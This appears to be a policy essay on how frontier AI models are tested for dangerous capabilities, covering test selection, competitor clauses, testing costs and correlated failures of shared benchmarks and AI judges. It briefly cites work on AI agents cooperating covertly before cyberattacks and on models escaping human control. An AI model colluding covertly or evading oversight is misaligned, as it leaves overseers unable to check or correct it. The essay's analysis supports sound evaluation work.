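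None of these reviews found a developer choosing a test because it would give a low score. OpenAI also placed its own model at Critical, the level that obliged it to add the most safeguards, which is some evidence against the view that developers choose tests this way. It seems that developers have both the opportunity and a motive to choose favourable tests, and that outsiders have few ways to tell how often they do.

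### Clauses that depend on competitors

Competition can weaken safeguards even if every test is sound, because some policies make a company's obligations depend on what its rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Anterola and colleagues analysed, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

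Other companies make this point more loosely. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind says its framework protects society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. The Beam report goes furthest because its definition of Critical depends on what rivals have already released. According to Stelling and colleagues, several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken together over time.

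Suppose each company may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 5 percent. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases, the total risk could be 63 percent higher ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$) without any company having broken its rule.

A serious argument for the clauses is that if anyone can download a dangerous model, a company that restricts an equally capable one mostly inconveniences its own customers, since attackers will use the free one. OpenAI's conditions are also meant to keep it from leading a decline in safeguards. But outsiders need comparable assessments of both models to check the claim that a rival's is equally dangerous and worse protected.

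A common minimum could help in two ways. First, it could fix the baseline so that it no longer moves with each release. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold already does something like this by comparing the model's effect with a world "without generative AI". Second, it could hold all covered companies to the same floor, so that fewer would have cause to invoke the clauses. Anterola and colleagues argue that a company with weaker or less verifiable triggers puts pressure on others to match it. They argue that a shared floor reduces this pressure and could carry real consequences once some body can enforce it. But the floor would not bind developers beyond the reach of US law, so a Chinese company that releases its weights could still trigger OpenAI's clause.

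Companies can also drop written commitments by revising their own policies, which they couldn't do with a legal minimum. Anthropic's policy once listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a category for which it had not yet settled a threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without settling one. Anthropic still tests for hacking, but its policy doesn't specify which result would trigger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's index recommends that Anthropic reverse changes it made in that version.

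### A common hazard scale

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona unveiled a plan on 17 November 2026 for the government to define AI danger levels, Targeted News Service reported. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) lists "no common measuring stick" as the first problem. Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with required safeguards, whereas a handful of AI developers define their own danger levels. According to the plan, without standards, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts are less certain about liability.

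Under the plan, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would model them on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

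A published scale would largely stop developers from choosing their own thresholds. They could no longer use the same word for different levels of danger, and the public could see which level the government had assigned to a model. However, the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August but did not release it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Outsiders can't check whether a developer has met an unpublished framework.

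The nuclear comparison is weaker on measurement. The Energy Department sorts facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can measure. Nobody can measure a model's hacking ability without first eliciting it, so a developer could accept the government's definition of a level and then choose tests that put its model below that level. The biosafety levels are a somewhat closer match, since they require expert judgement about how a pathogen spreads and how much harm it does. To deal with this problem, the second part of Kelly's plan places a team of federal examiners inside each leading company, with full access to models and facilities, and the scale would be much less useful without them.

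Six months is also very little time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier federal proposal, objects that even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capability lack agreed evaluation methods. That proposal left the government's testing centre to develop them later with the companies it would measure. The institute worried most that Congress might displace state laws at once and then wait years for a federal system that works. Kelly's agencies could probably write definitions in six months, but AISI needed almost that long to build a single range.

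### Whether a minimum would be strong enough

A minimum does the most good when it is higher than what many developers already do, but getting everyone to agree tends to lower it. Stelling and colleagues found that a company matching the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Legislators could therefore demand a good deal without requiring anything that no company had yet promised. The best combined score is only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75 percent for governance, so a minimum based on existing practice would improve how companies make decisions more than how they test.

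A proposal from Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell whether a minimum is too low. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk with nearly the same numbers, so Anthropic did not invent these figures, though they sound permissive. The threshold may be defensible as the trigger for blocking a release, but if it were also the trigger for testing, developers could skip the assessments that would reveal whether a model came close to it.

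A federal minimum can also lower standards if it replaces stricter state rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards that states could add to, and warned them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws.

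Developers may do no more than the common minimum, even if it is demanding. Once a company can show it has met the legal requirement, its safety team will find it harder to justify another month of tests, and the company may train its models to do well on the known ones. The careful developer in the example above would then stop running its other three tests. One answer is to require some testing beyond the common set, chosen by someone other than the developer. If an outside assessor added one independent test, also with a 20 percent miss rate, the chance of missing a dangerous model would fall from 20 percent to 4 percent.

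A rule can more easily specify which tests developers run than how hard they try to elicit a model's abilities. If every model had to be tested on The Last Ones, a developer could still choose a token budget too small for any model to finish it. The rule could also set a minimum budget and number of attempts, but it would be difficult to require engineers to try as hard to find a dangerous ability as they would to win a customer.

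Outside assessors are a better remedy for this, if they have real access and no stake in the outcome. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They want auditors to define their own metrics instead of validating methods the company has already picked. Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan calls for continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*), which would leave developers little scope to choose when they are tested. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has already given developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

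A developer that hires its own auditor may be able to choose a favourable one. If it can first sound out four auditors, each with an independent 20 percent chance of missing a danger, the earlier formula gives a 59 percent chance that at least one would miss it. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that the July version of one of the bills had the government license auditors but required each very large developer to retain its own. Licensing removes the worst auditors, but developers can still choose among the rest. To stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement. They also propose disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms, and suggest exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they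 examine.

A less demanding safeguard would be for a regulator to publish a list of tests and require developers to run each one or explain why they left it out. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a voluntary template for company policies, works a little like this. It has set headings for outside evaluators and for the contents of model reports, so a reader can see when a company has left one empty. Some explanations would be poor, and a developer could always plead lack of time. But a developer that ran four tests and published one would have to account for the other three. If it claimed never to have run them, it would be making a false statement to a regulator, which is much riskier than leaving a result out of a system card.

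## How common methods change the cost of testing

Outside auditors and additional tests make it harder for developers to select favourable results, but they add to the cost of testing. Common methods can lower the total cost because testers no longer build similar tests separately, but they can raise the cost for a small developer that would otherwise have tested less.

### What an assessment costs

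Building tasks is expensive before any model attempts them. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, describes a $500,000 grant to the research nonprofit FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so the flaws for ten tasks could cost up to $1 million before an engineer starts work. Testers also need somewhere safe to run untrusted code and a way to audit their calls to models. AISI observes that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch.

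Expert time may be scarcer than money. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), 金融界's Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview, reports that METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 a year. METR had 35 staff, and its founder, Beth Barnes, said talent, rather than funding, limited its growth. Consistent with this, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Human uplift studies also take a lot of people's time, and their prices are hard to find. A trial like the 153-participant one CSIS reports needs a laboratory, supervisors and pay for participants, and a new model generally needs a new trial. Measuring how well experts do without AI is closer to a one-time task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) notes that the human baseline for RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, took 71 expert attempts at problems with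 an eight-hour limit.

Computing costs depend on scale. AISI reports that some of Irregular's hardest hacking tasks cost nearly $100 per run, compared with an average of about $10 in AISI's own tests. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites AISI data that one 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a much larger exercise, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, according to Hugging Face's article. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

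The cost of running a test depends as much on the model's price as on the test itself. In April 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that the hacking benchmark Cybench cost $197 to run on GPT-4.5 and under $3 on each of two cheaper models. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of earth science and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. These figures are for one pass. Developers usually run more than one, and *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a development cycle can involve dozens of runs.

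Testing is still expensive, even though token prices have fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running one popular coding benchmark had stayed roughly constant, while the cost for some models had risen to thousands of dollars. Tasks are also getting longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week.

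Outside testing also creates costs for the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists secure document rooms, personnel screening and staff to oversee the testers, but gives no prices. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI staff had to arrange two versions of the model, access to its raw reasoning and a setup guide (METR, 2026).

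Delaying a release can cost more than the testing itself. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most outside evaluations. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $38 million over 20 business days. If its new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, the delay costs it nearly $4 million in revenue. The loss is smaller if testing overlaps with other work the company must do before release anyway.

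### The arithmetic of duplication

Suppose $J$ testers assess the same model, and each spends $S$ on setting up a test and $R$ on running it. If they all use different methods, they spend $J(S+R)$ in total. If they share one method but each runs it, they spend $S+JR$. If one tester runs it and the others accept the result, they spend $S+R$.

For a set of hacking tasks, assume $S$ is $500,000, the size of the FAR.AI grant. Running 100 tasks ten times each at $10 a run costs $10,000. Adding $40,000 for staff, about a month's pay at the top of METR's range, makes $R$ $50,000. For an uplift study, assume that the design costs $200,000 and each trial $1 million. With four testers, the totals are:

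| Arrangement | Formula | Hacking tasks | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different methods | $J(S+R)$ | $2.2 million | $4.8 million |
| One method, run four times | $S+JR$ | $0.7 million | $4.2 million |
| One result, accepted by all | $S+R$ | $0.55 million | $1.2 million |

Testers can save $(J-1)S$ just by adopting a common method. To save the further $(J-1)R$, they must also trust another tester's result. For the hacking tasks, a common method saves $1.5 million of the possible $1.65 million, so testers who share tasks but don't trust each other's results would miss only $0.15 million in savings. For the uplift study, a common method saves only $0.6 million, and trusting another tester's result saves a further $3 million.

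The balance also depends on how long a test stays useful. If the hacking tasks remained useful for ten models, each tester would spend as much on running them as on building them, and the savings on building and running would be equal. But hard tests can quickly become too easy, as AISI's Zero Energy range did. Set-up then makes up most of the cost, so a common method saves the most on the tests that will need replacing soonest.

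These sums leave out the cost of agreeing on a method and keeping it current, which could be considerable if four institutions with different threat models have to negotiate over every task.

Trust in another party's results is harder to arrange. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the safeguards worked. Accepting that result would have saved AISI the full cost of a test but left the public relying on the developer's word.

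Sharing records makes evaluations cheaper to check. Hugging Face's article argues that developers, academics, auditors and journalists keep paying for the same evaluations because most publish a single score without the underlying records. A common format for transcripts and settings would let a second tester inspect the first one's work without repeating it. The leaderboard's researchers found leaked test data by analysing their logs, and removed the affected setup. Reading logs takes staff time but avoids most of the computing cost. It can also expose a fault that an identical run would reproduce, though it would not reveal a capability that the first tester never tried to elicit.

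### What short testing periods do

Testers often get much less time than the EU code suggests. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days, used five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary.

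Preparing routine tests uses up part of the limited time developers give testers, so common methods are most valuable where that time is shortest. Suppose a tester needs four days to connect a new model to its tools and run routine tests. In a 10-day period, it has six days left for deeper work. If a common setup cuts the four days to one, it has nine. In a five-day period, the same change leaves the tester four days for deeper work instead of one.

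Duplication can also slow other testers down. Axios reports that several testers often share one connection to a model, with a cap on usage, so a tester repeating a routine benchmark may use up capacity that another needs. The latest ranges are slow even without a queue. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace on Zero Energy, ten consecutive attempts would take nearly 18 days. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a tool that ends testing where estimates are already precise and continues where they are uncertain, which reduces computing without requiring testers to share tests.

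The time that common methods save won't necessarily go into deeper tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators depend on companies to grant access voluntarily and have to stay on good terms with them. If a developer learns that testers can finish the common tests in three days, it may offer them only three days. A standard that makes routine testing faster would probably also need to set a minimum testing period.

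### The burden on small developers

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. Suppose the law requires both tests in the table and developers must pay for them. One hacking test and one uplift study cost $1.75 million. If security and staff to deal with outside testers cost another $250,000, the total is $2 million. Hugging Face's article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. Compliance would add 2 percent for a developer spending $100 million on training, but 40 percent for one spending $5 million. That could end the smaller developer's project, and it gives larger companies some reason to favour expensive rules.

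Common methods can also reduce this burden. If a public library supplied the hacking tasks and the study design for free, the small developer's bill would fall to $1.3 million, or 26 percent of its training budget. If a public body ran both tests, the developer would pay only the $250,000, or 5 percent. Relative to its budget, the small developer would still pay 20 times as much as the large one, but the cost would be much easier to afford. The burden therefore depends heavily on whether the standard provides free tests or only requires developers to run them.

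Legislators can also exempt small companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that will require independent audits from January 2028, but only for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies can afford an audit, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a company with few customers can still train a capable model. A threshold based on training computation is a better guide, though more efficient training would let dangerous models fall below it. Such a threshold also ignores the gains models make from larger token budgets after training.

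Free public testing avoids that problem if the public body has enough staff. NIST (2024) wrote that its ARIA evaluations use common tasks, data and metrics to reduce total research overhead, and that anyone able to follow the rules can submit a system. But NIST tests only what owners submit, so a developer that would rather not know its results can opt out. Capacity is also a problem. Founders Pledge says that the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards, and that nonprofits have stepped in to help. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a suggestion from France's AI evaluation institute for rationing effort, which is to start with light tests and investigate further where they find a signal. But a light test may miss the signal if its token budget is too small.

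AISI's open-source toolkit, Inspect, already has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that would have taken it months to build. METR built its evaluation platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that at least one government unit uses it. The collection mostly covers open benchmarks, so a small developer still has to find or build the tests that are too hazardous to publish. These tests are often the most important ones for assessing dangerous capabilities.

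Another remedy is to require less testing of models that resemble ones already assessed. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models running themselves beyond human control. It then checked that the new model's performance was in line with the trend and that its architecture, training incentives and permissions had not changed in ways critical to those risks. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that the lightest form of outside access might suit minor updates.

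When companies measure risk against the latest releases, each new model may look like a minor update, but small changes can add up. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model with the last one that completed the full waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor. The proposed wait would start at 10 days, might later rise to 90, and would not apply to models below a minimum level of capability.

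METR now favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of each model at release, at least for risks from misaligned AI. That would spread the fixed cost over many models at a large company, but a small developer that releases one model a year would save nothing.

### Which duplication is waste

Four testers save $1.5 million by sharing one set of hacking tasks, but some of that money paid for useful checks. When each tester has its own tasks and method, a second tester may catch what the first one missed. Replacing four sets of tasks with one therefore removes three independent checks, while cutting an identical rerun mainly removes a check on chance and on mistakes in carrying out the test. A budget would not show this difference, because it would list both changes simply as savings.

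Testers can keep much of the saving without giving up those checks. Suppose that $300,000 of the $500,000 set-up cost is for infrastructure and $200,000 is for tasks. If the four testers share infrastructure but write their own tasks, they spend $300,000 once and $250,000 each, or $1.3 million in total. That is $0.9 million less than before, three fifths of what a fully common test would save, and they still test the model on four different sets of tasks. The three additional sets cost the other $0.6 million, and whether they are worth it depends on how often testers find a danger with one set that they missed with another.

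## What is missed when everyone uses the same tests

A second set of tasks is worth running only if it catches dangers that the first set misses, which it can't do if both sets fail on the same models. Critics of shared methods therefore worry about an evaluation monoculture, in which most assessors rely on the same tests, tools or assumptions and so miss the same dangers.

### How much a second test adds

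Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that each of two tests misses a dangerous model, and let $r$ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both tests miss the model is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the answer for independent tests, and the second is the extra risk when tests tend to fail together. If each test misses 20 percent of dangerous models, the formula gives these shares of all dangerous models:

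| Correlation | Both tests miss | Second test catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The earlier example of an outside assessor's extra test assumed a correlation of zero. A less accurate test can be a better addition than a more accurate one if its misses are less correlated with those of the first test. If the second test misses 30 percent of dangerous models, independently of the first, both tests together miss only 6 percent. Two of the more accurate tests with a correlation of 0.5 would miss twice as many.

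This correlation would be hard to measure for dangerous capability tests. An assessor would need many models known to be dangerous, and a danger that every test missed is discovered only through a later test or a real attack. Software engineers have a similar problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Experiments are feasible with programs that fail more often, and the best-known experiment contradicted the assumption.

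### Why separate work can produce the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions in parallel and uses the majority's answer. This method is most promising if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

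Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from one specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Each was given different cases, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

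The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numerical precision is limited.

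Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, but they did not conclude that the method was useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that if the programs vote in groups of three, the average group is about ten times as reliable as the average single program. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs.

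Littlewood and colleagues also explain Eckhardt and Lee's theory of why keeping the teams apart is not enough. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones. The chance that two versions both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty across inputs.

The same reasoning applies to assessments, with tests in place of programs and dangerous models in place of inputs. Suppose that 80 percent of dangerous models show their abilities readily, and a typical test misses 10 percent of these. The other 20 percent show them only after long runs with good tools, and a typical test misses 60 percent of these. Each test then misses 20 percent overall. With two tests built separately, 8 percent of dangerous models would be missed by both, twice the share if the tests' misses were independent. With four, 2.6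 percent would be missed by all of them, compared with 0.16 percent if the misses were independent.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to versions that teams deliberately build by different methods. This approach, called forced diversity, helps most when inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another. In the example, an assessor could design the second test around long runs. That test might miss only 10 percent of the models that are hard to elicit, but 22.5 percent of the others, because long runs leave money for fewer tasks. It would still miss 20 percent overall, but only 3 percent of models would get past both tests, compared with 4 percent if the tests failed independently.

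Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming such a good result in a real project. They also warn that if the second method is much worse than the first, the pair can do worse than using the better method twice. An assessor choosing a second test therefore needs to know how accurate it is and which models it is likely to miss.

### How concentrated hazard testing is

Each thing that assessors share can spread a different error, and different people are in a position to notice it.

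| What assessors share | Error that could spread | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Everyone tests the expected attacks and nobody tests another route to harm | People outside the usual group of assessors, or investigators of real incidents |
| Tasks | A broken or narrow task lowers every model's score | Anyone who can inspect the task or read failed attempts |
| Software | A scoring bug marks successes as failures | Programmers who read the code, or a tester with a different tool |
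| Elicitation recipes | Every tester stops at the same token budget | A tester with a larger budget |
| Contracted evaluators | One firm's oversight enters several companies' assessments | A second firm with its own tasks |
| AI judges | The judge marks an unfamiliar but workable method as wrong | Human experts who grade some of the same answers |

AI companies already concentrate on a few threats, even though each wrote its own policy. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies, eleven cover biological weapons, at least ten cover cyberattacks, six cover automated AI research, and only two list persuasion or manipulation. Most of these companies would probably pay little attention to a route to severe harm outside the most common categories.

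Evaluators also share software. AISI reports that other government institutions, as well as METR and Apollo Research, use its toolkit, Inspect. A bug in how Inspect handles time limits, for example, could lower scores in several countries at once.

The same few outside evaluators, including METR, AISI and Irregular, assess rival developers' models. Tasks probably vary more between assessments than software or threat models do, because AISI and Irregular write their own tasks and developers have private tests. But outsiders can't tell how different the private tests are, and public benchmarks such as Cybench are reused across assessments.

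Elicitation methods can spread through joint exercises, as with the 2.5-million-token baseline that three government institutes shared in 2025, and through written guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check that early results broadly match developer-reported or other published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This helps evaluators discover when a hosting company is serving a degraded copy of the model. But it can also preserve a shared mistake, because a tester whose score matches the developer's has less reason to look further.

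### Faults in tests that many people use

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of AI agents, including Cybench. Seven had flaws in their tasks, such as shortcuts that let an agent pass without the relevant ability, and seven had flaws in how they judged success. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, because those tasks contained impossible requests and the scoring software only checked that the booking records had not changed.

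They also found faults in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. One kind of attack makes a database pause and extracts information from the delay. The scoring software looked for the pause command in the database's log, which included the command even if the database hadn't carried it out, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query. This fault overstated performance by 32.5 percent.

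In a hazard assessment, a fault like this one causes false alarms, but faults that lower scores are more worrying because they can hide a danger. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 problems had broken because websites had changed, and a leading agent's score was 28 points too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists further cases, including a scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task sets, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16 percent. An error of that size would put a true score of 55 percent below a danger threshold of 50 percent. If HCAST were the only prescribed test, every assessor would make the same mistake.

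Assessors who all use the same test also share the limits of its scope. *CyberGym* (2025) introduced a hacking benchmark of 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects, mainly about memory errors in C and C++ programs. Assessors who relied on it alone would learn little about website attacks or stolen passwords. A later audit, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), found inconsistent materials in 338 of the tasks, or 22.4 percent. In some tasks, the scoring software also accepted answers that triggered a different flaw from the intended one.

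A larger benchmark does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated audit that reported 219 flaws across agent benchmarks, most of which affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. A flaw in one task hardly changes the total score, but if a flaw affects every task, adding more tasks of the same kind leaves the score just as wrong. A second benchmark with different scoring could expose the error.

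Testers can often find such faults with little effort by reading logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends checking attempts that ended at a limit or with tool errors, suspiciously short successes, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Kirgis and colleagues analysed τ-bench's airline tasks and found that errors and ambiguities had understated, by nearly 50 percent, leading agents' ability to succeed five times in a row.

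### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Software can easily score a capture-the-flag task. Grading a written laboratory plan is much harder, so assessors may use another AI model as the judge. If they all use the same judge, its mistakes will affect every assessment, and using different judges helps less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

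Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, without giving them the correct answers. Such a judge accepts mistakes that it would have made and rejects correct answers that it would have got wrong. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Underrating matters more for dangerous capabilities, since a frontier model may well be more accurate than its judge, and an assessor could then report it as less capable than it is.

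AI judges also tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade 39 models and found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's score and its similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate. The judges had no reference answers, so a detailed marking guide written by experts would probably reduce the effect.

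Assessors sometimes use a panel of judges to reduce such errors. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide roughly as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges with uncorrelated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of models and prompts, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three. Adding another company's model helped more than adding a new prompt, because errors were more similar within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34).

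Other panels gave similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that shared errors remained across different model families, prompts and training seeds.

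A panel can still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer. None of these panels graded hazardous work, but the last result suggests that a hazard assessor should have an expert check any answer that even one model on the panel flags as dangerous, and accept some false alarms.

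The international network advises assessors to check AI judges against human grades on a representative sample. This should catch common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If an unusual but workable method appears in 1 percent of answers, a random sample of 50 will contain no example of it about 60 percent of the time.

### How much worse a standard would make it

Supporters of common tools reply that private tools have bugs too, and that fewer people look for them. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, and the international network advises evaluators to use established frameworks partly because these reduce mistakes in custom code. Widely used tests can still be flawed. The faults that Zhu and colleagues found were in tests that leading developers were already using, though they audited those tests partly because they were popular.

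Whether a shared tool is safer depends on how many assessors test each model. Suppose a private tool has a 10 percent chance of a bug serious enough to hide a danger, and a shared tool has a 2 percent chance because more people check it. With one assessor, sharing cuts the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent. With four assessors whose private tools have independent bugs, the chance that all four miss the danger is 0.01 percent, compared with 2 percent if they share a tool. Frontier models often have only a few outside assessors, which strengthens the case for shared tools.

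Aircraft makers have disagreed about a similar choice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used separately developed versions of software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Assessors who work separately to stay independent could also lose the chance to correct one another.

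Another reply is that assessors share assumptions even without a standard. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 tests of whether agents behave safely. It classed 34 as sandboxed, meaning the agent works in an artificial environment, and only 5 as more realistic. In 26 of the tests, agents had restricted tools, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is safe or merely lacks the means to do harm.

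If the errors of two such tests have a correlation of 0.4, both tests miss 10.4 percent of dangerous models in the earlier example. Replacing them with one common test raises this to 20 percent, which is still bad but a smaller increase than from the 4 percent that independent tests would both miss. So critics exaggerate the harm of a standard if they compare it with full independence. This doesn't show that letting assessors choose their own tests is safe, however. Knight and Leveson concluded that relying on chance to produce diversity may not be effective. A standard could require some diversity, for example by asking for a second test based on a different threat model.

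### Scoring software and threat models

A bug in shared scoring software and a gap in a shared threat model could each hide the same danger from everyone, but the bug is much easier to find and fix. A programmer can test the software on answers whose correct scores are known. If testers have kept the models' answers, they can often correct old results by rescoring those answers, without paying for new runs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that logs include what the grader saw, its marking guide and its decision, which would make such corrections easier.

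If a threat model omits an attack, nobody tries it, so there are no results to rescore later. Larger token budgets and better judges won't reveal the gap either. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes how efficiently evaluators search within a stated threat model from how quickly they discover uncatalogued kinds of harm. It regards automation as the right tool for searching, but for discovery it recommends lasting involvement by evaluators from outside the developers' own circle, with funding and formal mandates. It also proposes that every benchmark declare which languages, jurisdictions and settings it leaves out.

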